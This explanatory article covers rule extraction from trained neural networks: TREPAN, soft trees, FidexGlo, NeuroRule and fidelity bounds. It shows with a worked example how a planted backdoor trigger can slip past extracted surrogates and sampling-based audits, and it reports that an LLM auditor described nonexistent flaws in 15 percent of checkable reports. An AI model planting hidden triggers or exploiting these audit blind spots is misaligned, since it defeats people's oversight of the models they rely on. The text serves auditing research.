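# Extracting rules and programs from neural networks, and whether the extracted version keeps hidden behavior

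## What is extracted from a network, and what does fidelity measure?

Rule extraction takes a trained neural network and produces a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, a finite automaton, a formula or a short program. The extracted model, which stands for the network, is called a *surrogate*. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the earliest extraction method to 1988. Researchers have since applied the idea to networks that diagnose heart disease, find genes in DNA, predict exchange rates and control elevators. One common motive is trust, since a doctor or an engineer who has to rely on a network wants to see how it reaches its answers.

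*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's predictions. These goals conflict because a description short enough to read usually has to leave something out. Whether the omission matters depends on who is reading and how "closely" is defined.

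### Why the weights do not read as rules

From the outside, a network is a function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For example, a network that screens loan applications might take yes/no facts about the applicant and return "approve" or "refuse".

Inside, the network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve or threshold to get its own output. For unit i the total is

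net_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j + θ_i

where a_j is the output of unit j in the layer below, w_ij the weight on the connection and θ_i the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases little by little until the network's answers on example data come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the numbers by hand, and nobody needs to know what any of them stands for.

With a very small network, one can work out what they stand for. Craven gives a network of five yes/no features and a single output unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. A feature counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the network answers yes when the total exceeds 0. Suppose features 1 and 2 are on and feature 5 is off. The total is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Feature 3 can only raise it and feature 4 has no effect, so the answer is yes whatever their values. The same reasoning yields three rules that together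 reproduce the network on all 32 possible inputs:

- yes, if features 1, 2 and 3 are on;
- yes, if features 1 and 2 are on and feature 5 is off;
- yes, if features 1 and 3 are on and feature 5 is off.

Every condition is necessary. For example, without the condition on feature 5, the middle rule would also cover inputs that the network rejects, with totals as low as −3.

Any network with yes/no inputs and a fixed set of output classes has some exact rule set of this kind, because it has only finitely many possible inputs, but the set may be far too large to find or read. Craven lists several reasons why inspection fails on realistic networks. One is that they have too many weights and biases. A typical network had hundreds or thousands in 1996, and the largest now have trillions. Another is that hidden units, which sit between input and output, combine features, so the effect of one feature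 depends on the values of others and can't be read from any single weight. Hidden units also tend not to match concepts that people use. A meaningful property of the input often corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many such patterns.

### Four kinds of surrogate

One small function can illustrate every format. Suppose a network approves an application when at least two of three features, a, b and c, are on. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, call this type of condition an *m-of-n expression*, here 2-of-{a, b, c}.

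A **decision tree** asks one question at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict:

```
a on?
├─ yes: b on?
│       ├─ yes: approve
│       └─ no:  c on?  yes: approve / no: refuse
└─ no:  b on?
        ├─ yes: c on?  yes: approve / no: refuse
        └─ no:  refuse
```

In a **rule list**, the reader goes down the lines and stops at the first one that applies:

```
if a and b are on, approve
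else if a and c are on, approve
else if b and c are on, approve
else refuse
```

A **finite automaton** reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. This one reads the values of a, b and c in turn, starting in the state "none":

```
none:   on → one,    off → none
one:    on → two,    off → one
two:    on → two,    off → two
approve if the final state is "two"
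```

Automata suit recurrent networks, which process sequences and feed some of their own unit values back in at the next step. Those values are real numbers, so the network doesn't come with the discrete states an automaton needs. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, describe the usual way to create them: divide the space of possible values into regions, treat each region as one state, and record which state each input symbol moves the network to.

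A **program** can use arithmetic, loops and variables:

```
def decide(a, b, c):
    return a + b + c >= 2
```

The choice of format hardly matters with three features, but it matters a good deal on larger problems. If each rule names the ten features it requires, expressing "at least 10 of 20 features are on" takes 184,756 rules, one for every way of choosing ten features from twenty. The program still takes one line. A surrogate's readability therefore depends on both how complicated the function is and how well the surrogate's language fits it.

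*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine deep networks with symbolic models. Of these, 79 extract a symbolic model from a trained network. Across all 273, rule sets and decision trees remain the dominant form of explanation, but logic and programs are becoming more common in language processing and planning. The review also found that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways, which makes results hard to compare.

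### Asking the network, or opening it

Extraction methods also differ in how much of the network they use. The standard division comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (1995).

*Query-based extraction*, called "pedagogical" in the literature, fits a readable model to a network's outputs on chosen inputs. The algorithm TREPAN, for example, builds a decision tree this way. The method doesn't need access to the weights, so it works on any model that can be queried, not only neural networks.

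*Weight-based extraction*, or "decompositional" extraction, works from the network's weights and units. It describes each unit with rules and then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network that has five features and three hidden units. The first hidden unit is on when features 1 and 2 are on, the second when features 2, 3 and 4 are on, and the third when feature 5 is on. The output is yes when any hidden unit is on. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule describes the whole network, which outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are on, if features 2, 3 and 4 are on, or if feature 5 is on. The step from weights to rules often approximates every hidden unit as either fully on or fully off, so the rules don't represent the values in between that real units also take.

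"Eclectic" methods mix the two, examining the units but stating rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

For a long time, researchers tested nearly all of these methods on small networks. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) lists fourteen algorithms, only one of which, DeepRED, was designed for networks with more than two hidden layers.

### Fidelity, and the distribution inside it

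*Fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which surrogate and network give the same output. Write f for the network, g for the surrogate and D for the distribution, meaning a specification of how often each possible input turns up. Then

fidelity of g to f under D = Pr over x drawn from D of [ f(x) = g(x) ]

Researchers usually estimate this on test data. In the TREPAN paper, Craven and Shavlik report the percentage of test-set examples on which the tree and the network choose the same class. D here is whatever process produced the test set, and papers often don't mention it.

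The input distribution D is worth stating because it is part of the definition of fidelity. The same surrogate and network have a separate fidelity score for each distribution, and even if they score 100 percent under one D, they can still disagree on any input to which that D gives probability zero.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, shows that choosing where to measure fidelity is awkward for a network that acts in an environment, such as a driving controller. One can compare the surrogate with the network in the situations the network gets into when it drives, or in those the surrogate gets into when it drives. These differ because a slightly different turn of the wheel puts the car somewhere else on the road a moment later. One can also compare them in situations of special interest, such as those where a wrong action has serious consequences.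 Bewley argues that these options generally yield different fidelity scores, and that the right one depends on what the investigator wants to know.

A surrogate's *fidelity gap* is the difference between its agreement with the network on ordinary inputs and on rare or unfamiliar ones. A single fidelity score computed under one input distribution D cannot reveal this gap.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

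Accuracy compares a model with the right answer. Fidelity compares a surrogate with the network, right or wrong. Four loan applications and two surrogates show the difference:

| Application | Right answer | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
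| 4 | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

The network makes one mistake, on application 4. Surrogate A repeats the mistake, so its fidelity is 100 percent and its accuracy is 75 percent. Surrogate B corrects it, so its fidelity is 75 percent and its accuracy is 100 percent. A lender would rather use B, but someone trying to find out what is wrong with the network would not learn about the mistake from B and might conclude that nothing is wrong.

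Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described a fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Where the network errs, a surrogate cannot match both the network and the correct answer, and if there are only two possible answers, it must match one of them. A surrogate with perfect fidelity has exactly the network's accuracy, so one that is more accurate than the network must sometimes disagree with it. An earlier survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had recommended judging extracted rules on both measures, as well as on comprehensibility and consistency across training sessions. Zhou argued that the field was confusing two projects. In rule extraction *using* networks, the network is a tool for producing a good, readable model, so fidelity should not be part of the evaluation. The goal of rule extraction *for* networks is to understand the network, so the evaluation should leave out accuracy.

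Bewley goes further and calls a surrogate that generalizes better than its network "an actively bad result" for anyone studying the network, because the surrogate can hide the network's limitations. Bewley also cites experiments with decision trees trained to copy car-driving policies. The largest trees were the closest copies, scoring above 99.9 percent on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

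It seems right not to require one surrogate to serve both purposes. But the two are harder to separate in practice than in Zhou's scheme, since people who extract a model to understand a network may later be tempted to use it in place of the network.

### The input that almost never occurs

An *audit* is an examination of a network to find out what it will do, including things that its builder did not disclose or did not notice. Unlike a data analyst, an auditor cannot reasonably ignore a case that comes up once in a million.

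A *trigger* is a rare input pattern that switches a network to behavior it does not otherwise show. A *backdoor* is a trigger and the behavior it switches on, planted by someone on purpose. How often a backdoor's trigger appears in past data is a poor guide to how often it will appear in future use, because whoever planted it can submit it at will and has every reason to choose a pattern that ordinary users and testers will not enter by chance. Even a trigger that arose by accident can matter despite being rare, if the behavior it switches on is harmful enough.

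Some extraction methods never consider feature combinations that are missing from the training set. Craven and Shavlik, in their data-mining article, describe an early algorithm by Saito and Nakano that limits its search this way to save effort. If no training example has features 1 and 2 both on, the algorithm never tests a rule that requires both. This is reasonable for summarizing data, but it means that a trigger absent from the training examples the algorithm searches will not appear in the rules, whatever the network does with it.

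A small invented network, the *20-feature example*, illustrates the problem. Each input consists of 20 yes/no features, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The network approves an input when at least two of the first three features are on (the 2-of-3 rule), which holds for exactly half of the inputs. It also approves one other input, the trigger, which is a single exact setting of all 20 features that the 2-of-3 rule would reject because at most one of the first three is on.

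Two hidden units are enough to build such a network. One has weight 1 on each of the first three features, weight 0 on the others and a bias of −1.5, so its total is positive when at least two of the three are on. The other detects the trigger, with weight 1 on every feature that is on in the trigger and weight −1 on every other feature. If k features are on in the trigger, a bias of 0.5 − k makes this unit's total 0.5 for the trigger and −0.5 or lower for every other input. The output unit approves when either hidden unit is on. A weight-based method could read the trigger directly from these weights, though training seldom produces weights this tidy. A query-based method would have to submit that one input among the million to find the trigger.

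A surrogate that contains only the 2-of-3 rule agrees with the network on 1,048,575 of 1,048,576 inputs. If D makes every input equally likely, its fidelity is above 99.9999 percent. If somebody has learned to use the trigger and one application in a hundred carries it, the same surrogate's fidelity is 99 percent overall and zero on the trigger alone.

Measuring the surrogate's accuracy doesn't reveal the omission either. If the lender intended the 2-of-3 rule, the surrogate is right on every input and the network is wrong on one, so the surrogate is both an almost perfect copy and an improvement on the original. The rule list would need only one more line, with twenty conditions, to reach 100 percent fidelity under every distribution. But to write that line, the auditor has to know which one of the 524,288 inputs rejected by the rule is approved by the network.

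## How do methods that only query the network build a tree, and where do rare inputs drop out?

A query-based extraction algorithm can create any input, submit it to the network and record the output, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm has only a fixed set of labeled examples. The classic case is TREPAN, a tree-building algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. Its steps are simple enough to follow by hand on the 20-feature example.

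### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's predictions, even when those are wrong, because the tree has to describe the network. TREPAN then uses the network as an *oracle*, which returns a class for any input.

TREPAN makes up inputs by drawing each feature's value separately, at the rate that value occurs in the training data. For continuous features, it fits a smooth curve to the observed values and draws from that. If 30 percent of loan applicants in the data own a home, about 30 percent of the made-up applicants will too, whatever their income or age, so some of them resemble nobody in the training data.

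Each split in a decision tree divides the examples, so an ordinary algorithm chooses its lowest splits from only a handful of them. To avoid this, TREPAN adds made-up inputs at every node that satisfy all the splits above it. It considers at least 1,000 instances before choosing a split, counting both training examples and made-up inputs.

The order of growth is also unusual. TREPAN always expands the leaf with the most to gain, scoring each leaf n by

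f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that end up at n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and gets a tenth of them wrong scores 0.04. A leaf that receives one input in a million and gets it wrong scores 0.000001. This is a sensible way to spend a small number of nodes, but it puts rare inputs last by design.

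Each split is an m-of-n expression. A greedy search starts from the best single-feature split and adds one condition at a time, either keeping m as it is or raising it by one, for as long as the classes come apart better. The yardstick is information gain, in bits. A split that perfectly separates two equally common classes gains 1 bit, and a split that leaves the same mix on both sides gains 0. (The 1995 version adjusts the gain for how evenly the split divides the instances, while Craven's thesis of 1996 uses the plain gain.)

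A node stays a leaf when nearly everything that reaches it belongs to one class. TREPAN keeps querying until the chance that the true share of the most common class is below 1 − ε is less than δ. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05, so a leaf must be at least 95 percent pure, with 95 percent confidence. Under a formula in Craven's thesis, z²(1 − ε)/ε with z = 1.645, 52 answers are enough if they all give the same class. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (the nodes that hold a split).

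### How faithful the trees were

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognizing protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The table includes C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the data without a network. All figures are averages over several rounds of training and testing.

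| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 | Internal nodes: TREPAN | Internal nodes: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

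These trees are impressive summaries of their networks. With about ten splits each, they are more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and for protein-coding DNA the C4.5 tree is fifteen times as large. But they are less faithful as copies. The promoter tree disagrees with its network on one test sequence in seven, and the protein-coding tree disagrees with its network on about 1,500 of 20,000 examples, and neither tree shows where these disagreements occur.

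Craven later examined where an extracted tree disagreed with a network that controls elevators. The tree matched the network in roughly 90 percent of situations, and most of the mismatches came where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Such disagreements probably do little harm. A trigger could cause a different kind of mismatch, in which the network strongly favors one answer and the tree gives another.

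### The trigger's route through the algorithm

Suppose each feature in the 20-feature example is on half the time, so a made-up input is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 possible ones.

A TREPAN tree can represent both the 2-of-3 rule and the trigger. A single 20-of-20 split, which requires all twenty features to have the trigger's values, represents the trigger. TREPAN restricts the reuse of a feature in m-of-n splits along one path, which could prevent the 20-of-20 split from being placed below a 2-of-3 split on the first three features. But a 17-of-17 split on the other features, followed by at most three single-feature splits, can test for the same trigger. The whole network fits into five internal nodes, well under the limit of 15.

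At the root, TREPAN uses 1,000 instances. The chance that the trigger is among them is 1,000 in 1,048,576, or about one in a thousand. Without it, the sample fits the 2-of-3 rule perfectly. Splitting on feature 1 alone gains about 0.19 bits, 1-of-{1, 2} gains 0.31, and 2-of-{1, 2, 3} gains the full 1 bit, so the search reaches the 2-of-3 rule in two steps.

The root now has two branches. The network approves every input on the first. The second holds 524,288 inputs, and the network refuses all of them except the trigger. TREPAN draws inputs from this second branch and makes it a leaf after 52 refusals. The chance that the trigger is among those 52 draws is about one in ten thousand. Both branches are now leaves, so the algorithm stops, and the finished tree has one internal node.

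The sampling step therefore loses the trigger, and the later steps would do little to recover it. In the one run in a thousand where the trigger appears at the root, a split that isolated it perfectly would gain about 0.001 bits, compared with 0.99 for the 2-of-3 split. The stopping rule would then allow the trigger to remain in a leaf labeled "refuse", because one approval among hundreds of refusals is well within the 5 percent allowance. The network could approve 26,214 of the inputs in that leaf, and the leaf would still be 95 percent pure.

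Raising the size limit changes nothing, because the tree never came near it. If TREPAN were forced to keep splitting the "refuse" leaf, its choice of splits would be arbitrary, because every sampled answer there is the same and every possible split has a gain of zero. Splitting on nine of the remaining features would break the leaf into 512 regions of 1,024 inputs each. With 1,000 queries in every region, or 512,000 in total, TREPAN would have a 62 percent chance of hitting the trigger. The same number of random queries among the refused inputs would have the same chance, so the larger tree helps only because it comes with more queries.

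The version in Craven's thesis has a stricter stopping rule, which keeps a node open if the network gives even one sampled input a different answer from the rest. Craven ran it with at least 10,000 instances per node and up to 31 internal nodes. With samples this large, the chance of finding the trigger in the "refuse" branch rises to about one in 52. Because TREPAN can generate its own inputs, it could then split around the trigger, draw new inputs from the smaller region and isolate the trigger within a few more splits. The final tree may still omit the trigger, because this version returns whichever tree in the growing sequence has the highest fidelity on held-out examples, and nodes for one input in a million don't improve that score unless the held-out examples include it.

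These odds are also generous, because they assume each feature is on half the time. If each feature is on in only 10 percent of the training data and the trigger has ten features on, a made-up input matches the trigger about once in 29 billion draws. If the trigger contains a value that never occurs in the training data, TREPAN never draws the trigger.

A *subset query*, which tests whether all inputs in a region belong to a given class, would catch the trigger. For the region where at most one of the first three features is on, the answer would be no. Craven and Shavlik had used subset queries in an earlier algorithm, but Craven left them out of TREPAN because they are hard to answer for networks with hidden layers, whereas almost any model can classify a single input. TREPAN also lacks an equivalence check, which some algorithms for learning automata use to test for remaining disagreements.

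### Why the sampling favors ordinary inputs

Craven decided against drawing inputs evenly from the whole input space, which would have given unusual inputs more weight. A short tree often cannot match the network everywhere, so Craven wanted it to match where real data are likely to fall.

This choice helped on test data, where uniform sampling clearly lowered fidelity on three of six tasks. One of them was diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where the features depend strongly on one another and the usual made-up inputs were already misleading. Fidelity on that task rose from 89.3 percent to over 95 percent when TREPAN used only the training examples.

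These results create an awkward incentive for auditing, because anyone who tunes the sampling to raise fidelity on test data may well move the queries toward ordinary inputs and away from those that could contain a trigger.

### Soft trees and optimal trees

Later methods have changed the surrogate's form and how it is fitted more than how the inputs are chosen. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree by *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Each internal node of the tree computes a weighted sum of all the input features and converts it into the probability of taking the right branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree outputs the set from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Training adjusts all the nodes together instead of adding them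 one by one.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45 percent accuracy when trained on the true labels. It reached 96.76 percent when trained on a blend of the labels and the network's class probabilities. The network reached 99.21 percent. Frosst and Hinton give no fidelity figures, which fits their aim of replacing the network with the tree at test time.

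The soft tree learns from ordinary training inputs. Frosst and Hinton suggest adding unlabeled or generated ones, but the generated inputs would come from a distribution close to the data. Nothing directs the training toward rare inputs, and one part of it works against them. To stop nodes from sending nearly everything the same way, Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits,

−λ · [0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)]

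where α is the average share of inputs that go right and λ sets the penalty's strength. An even split costs 0.69λ. A node that sets aside one input in a million costs 6.9λ, ten times as much. The penalty halves with each level of depth, so it matters least near the leaves.

Another possible improvement is to replace greedy growth with an exact search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, notes that solvers that find optimal decision trees could also find optimal surrogates, using the teacher's outputs in place of the true labels. But such a tree is optimal only for the points the solver receives. If the trigger is not among them, the best small tree for the 20-feature example is the 2-of-3 tree TREPAN already finds.

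### Rule sets with gaps

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from models that include deep image networks. The FidexGlo algorithm builds a rule around each training example, adding at each step the condition that most increases the rule's fidelity on the training set. It then ranks the rules by how many examples each one covers and keeps them in that order until together they cover the whole training set. FidexGlo computes the possible thresholds for its conditions from the weights of the first layer, so it is not purely query-based. For image networks, Bologna and colleagues insert an extra layer that rounds the inputs to a fixed set of values.

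On an image task of finding cracks in buildings, fidelity was above 99 percent with about 1,100 rules, and on telling happy faces from others it was 93 percent. FidexGlo builds rules only from training examples and does not favor rare ones. By default, a rule must cover at least two examples, so a rule with perfect fidelity cannot single out the trigger in the 20-feature example unless the training set contains that input twice.

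A tree assigns a class to every possible input, but a rule set like this can leave some inputs uncovered. An auditor can see such a gap, which makes it better than a confident wrong answer. Bologna and colleagues note that gaps can occur in regions the training examples did not reach, and they suggest building a new rule when such an input arrives.

Reported fidelity can depend a good deal on how researchers score inputs that no rule covers. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule extraction method to three image tasks and counted every uncovered input as agreement with the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, they report 22,233 rules and a fidelity of 76.55 percent, but 24.42 percent of the test images activated no rule. Excluding those images lowers fidelity to about 69 percent. For facial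 expressions, where 16.01 percent of images activated no rule, excluding them lowers fidelity from 91.49 to about 90 percent. For MNIST, with 2.13 percent uncovered, it barely changes the reported 99.05 percent.

In the 20-feature example, however, gaps would not reveal the trigger, because three short rules for refusal (features 1 and 2 off, 1 and 3 off, or 2 and 3 off) cover every input that the 2-of-3 rule rejects, including the trigger.

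### Evolved rules and language-model auditors

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses simulated evolution to find rule sets. It recombines and mutates candidate sets and favors those that match the network's answers most often. It compares answers on the original training data when they are available. Otherwise, it creates inputs by drawing each feature at random from within its observed range, which gives unusual combinations more weight than the training data do. But it draws only as many random inputs as the original data set contained, and it doesn't target inputs where the rules and the network disagree.

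Inputs that match no rule go to a default rule, which predicts the most common class. An optional second objective rewards rule sets with fewer conditions. In the 20-feature example, an exact rule for the trigger would add twenty conditions. The sample is unlikely to include the trigger, and even if it did, the rule would usually gain only one match.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tested on inputs with extreme values, which they had kept out of the network's training. They report that the rule sets sometimes outperformed the network, particularly on these inputs. The rule sets therefore depart from the network on some of the inputs where its behavior is least familiar, which for an auditor is the problem Bewley warned about.

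Language models offer the most flexible way to choose queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a medical model's predictions. The language model wrote code to choose the inputs, then produced a surrogate formula and a list of problems. The 32 audited models, eight of them neural networks, predicted death or disability after a stroke. The surrogates reproduced the models' outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, at 0.941.

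Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs without any hint that planted flaws existed. However, 15 percent of its checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

This is good evidence that freely chosen queries can uncover flaws nobody has described in advance. But these flaws were common. Some affected subgroups that held 6 to 13 percent of patients, so a random sample of 1,000 patients would include about 60 or more from the subgroup. The others changed predictions across a wide range of some feature or reversed the effect of a known risk factor. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. None of them resembled a trigger, so the experiment does not show whether a language model would look for one, or how it would choose among a million inputs if it did.

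## What does a high fidelity score on test data prove?

A fidelity score is an average, so a group of inputs affects it only in proportion to how often that group turns up. Suppose a share p of the inputs drawn from a distribution D carries a trigger and the rest are ordinary. Then

fidelity under D = (1 − p) × F_ordinary + p × F_trigger

where F_ordinary is the fidelity on ordinary inputs alone and F_trigger the fidelity on trigger inputs alone. F_trigger lies between 0 and 1, so it can move the total by at most p. Take a surrogate that matches its network on 98 percent of ordinary inputs, and let one input in 100,000 carry the trigger. If the surrogate is wrong on every trigger input, its overall fidelity is 97.999 percent. If it is right on all of them, its fidelity is 98.000 percent. A test set of a few thousand examples is far too small to separate those two numbers.

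Rearranging the formula shows how little such a score guarantees. Write F for the overall fidelity. In the worst case, all of the disagreement, 1 − F, falls on trigger inputs, so the most that follows is

F_trigger ≥ 1 − (1 − F) / p

With F = 0.98 and p = 0.00001, the right-hand side is −1,999, so it sets no limit. A fidelity score limits the disagreement within a group of inputs only when the total disagreement is smaller than the group's share of all inputs. The most faithful TREPAN tree in Craven and Shavlik's 1995 tests scored 95.9 percent, so it could disagree with the network on every member of any group that makes up less than 4.1 percent of the inputs.

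### What n agreeing samples rule out

Some surrogates score much higher. In the best case, an auditor draws n fresh inputs from D and the surrogate agrees with the network on all of them.

Suppose the true rate of disagreement under D is q. The chance that n independent draws all show agreement is (1 − q)^n. A large q would make such a run unlikely, so the run is evidence that q is small. The largest q that would still produce it 5 percent of the time satisfies

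(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so q ≈ 3/n. So with 95 percent confidence, the surrogate and the network disagree on at most about 3/n of the inputs drawn from D.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, and credits the formula to Hanley. After 300 operations without a complication, the risk of one in each operation could still be as high as 1 percent.

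If the surrogate agrees with the network on ten thousand random samples, the limit on its error rate is 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In the 20-feature example, with every input equally likely, the surrogate could still be wrong on up to 314 inputs, and the trigger is a single input. Lowering the limit to one input takes 3 × 1,048,576 samples, or about 3.1 million. Trying every possible input takes a third as many queries and gives certainty. Random sampling needs more queries because it repeats inputs, and after 1,048,576 random draws there is still a 37 percent chance of having missed the trigger. Without a hint about where the trigger is, no other way of choosing queries does much better than trying every input.

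Listing every input becomes impossible as the number of features grows. With 200 yes/no features there are about 1.6 × 10^60 inputs, and trying them all at a billion queries per second would take some 5 × 10^43 years. The 3/n rule still works because it doesn't depend on the number of features. But even after three million agreeing samples, the surrogate and network could still disagree on about 10^54 inputs.

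The rule also assumes that the auditor did not use the samples to build the surrogate. A single disagreement on the samples raises the limit above 3/n, so the 3/n limit does not apply to most published surrogates, which disagree with their networks on several percent of test inputs.

### Inputs from another source

The 3/n rule bounds the disagreement rate q only under D, the distribution that produced the samples. Inputs that D never produces do not affect q, so the rule does not cover them.

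For inputs that D does produce, the limit on disagreement also implies a looser limit under a new distribution. If the new distribution gives no input more than c times the probability that D gives it, the rate of disagreement under the new distribution is at most c × q. In the 20-feature example, someone who submits the trigger in one application out of a hundred makes it about 10,500 times as common as it is under uniform sampling. This raises the limit from one in 1,048,576 to 1 percent, and a surrogate that is wrong on every trigger application would still satisfy it. Whoever planted the trigger decides how often to use it, so the auditor cannot bound c in advance.

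Networks can also differ outside the sampled distribution even when nobody has planted a hidden behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of round brackets. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like (()()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets.

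All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tried strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but in an invalid order. Some networks rejected nearly all of these, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted nearly all, as they would if they only counted brackets. A small third group judged the strings by the first symbol alone. These networks did not do this on familiar strings, where it would have misjudged half of the invalid ones, so the unfamiliar strings acted as a trigger that nobody had planted.

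A surrogate that counts brackets gives the same output as one that checks nesting on every familiar string. The two therefore have the same fidelity to any one of these networks, at least 99 percent, and an auditor could not tell which one describes the network, however much familiar test data they used.

Looking inside the networks did help. An *attention head* is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier symbols each position draws on. Networks with a head that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, though, and the most common type of tracking head even made networks less likely to follow the rule. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with that type of head followed it more often. Finding the correlation also required hundreds of networks trained on the same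 task, whereas an auditor usually has only one.

### Near-perfect copies that fail on new structures

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured how fidelity changes when a simplified network receives inputs unlike its training data. The networks learned to predict the next symbol in strings made of 20 types of bracket, in which every bracket has to close in the right order. The training set held 200,000 strings, nested at most ten deep. The paper scored the networks on closing brackets that stood at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

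The networks were tiny transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The first layer seems to work out how deeply nested each position is, and the second seems to use this depth to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. For this, the second layer computes two lists of 32 numbers for each position, a "key" and a "query" (unrelated to an auditor's queries), and each position attends most to the earlier position whose key best fits its query.

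Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways and left the rest of the network alone:

- *Projection* keeps only the few directions in which keys and queries vary most, as measured on 1,000 training strings.
- *Clustering* sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups, then replaces each new one with the center of the nearest group.
- *One-hot attention* makes every position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score. It uses no data.

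Researchers interpret such simplified parts to explain the whole network, though the parts are not yet readable surrogates like a rule list. Older methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks rely on the same kind of clustering. Friedman and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing the brackets that the simplified and original networks predict.

| Test strings | Accuracy of original network | Fidelity after projection or clustering | Fidelity with one-hot attention |
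|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket structures seen in training, with other bracket types | perfect | close to 100%, even with 4 of 32 dimensions | high |
| Unseen structures | almost perfect | clearly lower | high |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly lower | lower |

A projection onto four dimensions appears to explain the network very well on familiar structures. On unseen structures, the original network makes almost no errors, but the projected version often gives a different answer. Anyone who relied on the projection would conclude that the network generalizes worse than it does.

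When the simplified versions make mistakes, they tend to pick an opening bracket that is off by an even number of positions. This happens because they preserve whether the depth is odd or even, which is the strongest signal in the keys and queries after depth and position themselves, but blur the finer differences. The odd-or-even signal is usually enough on familiar structures. With deeper nesting, a projection onto eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases that the original network handled correctly.

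The set of familiar structures contains only short strings, of at most 30 symbols, because long strings hardly ever repeat a structure exactly. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings from the training distribution. Almost all of these had unseen structures, and the results on them nearly matched those on long strings with unseen structures. An auditor who tested on fresh random samples would therefore have noticed this part of the fidelity gap, and the 3/n rule would have applied to it. Sampling from the training distribution could not have revealed the drop on deeper nesting, because strings in that distribution never nest more than ten levels deep.

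### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers trained to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time by projecting its keys and queries. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified version agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the network had not seen. Agreement was lower overall where the original network was wrong. It was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also indicates which bracket comes next.

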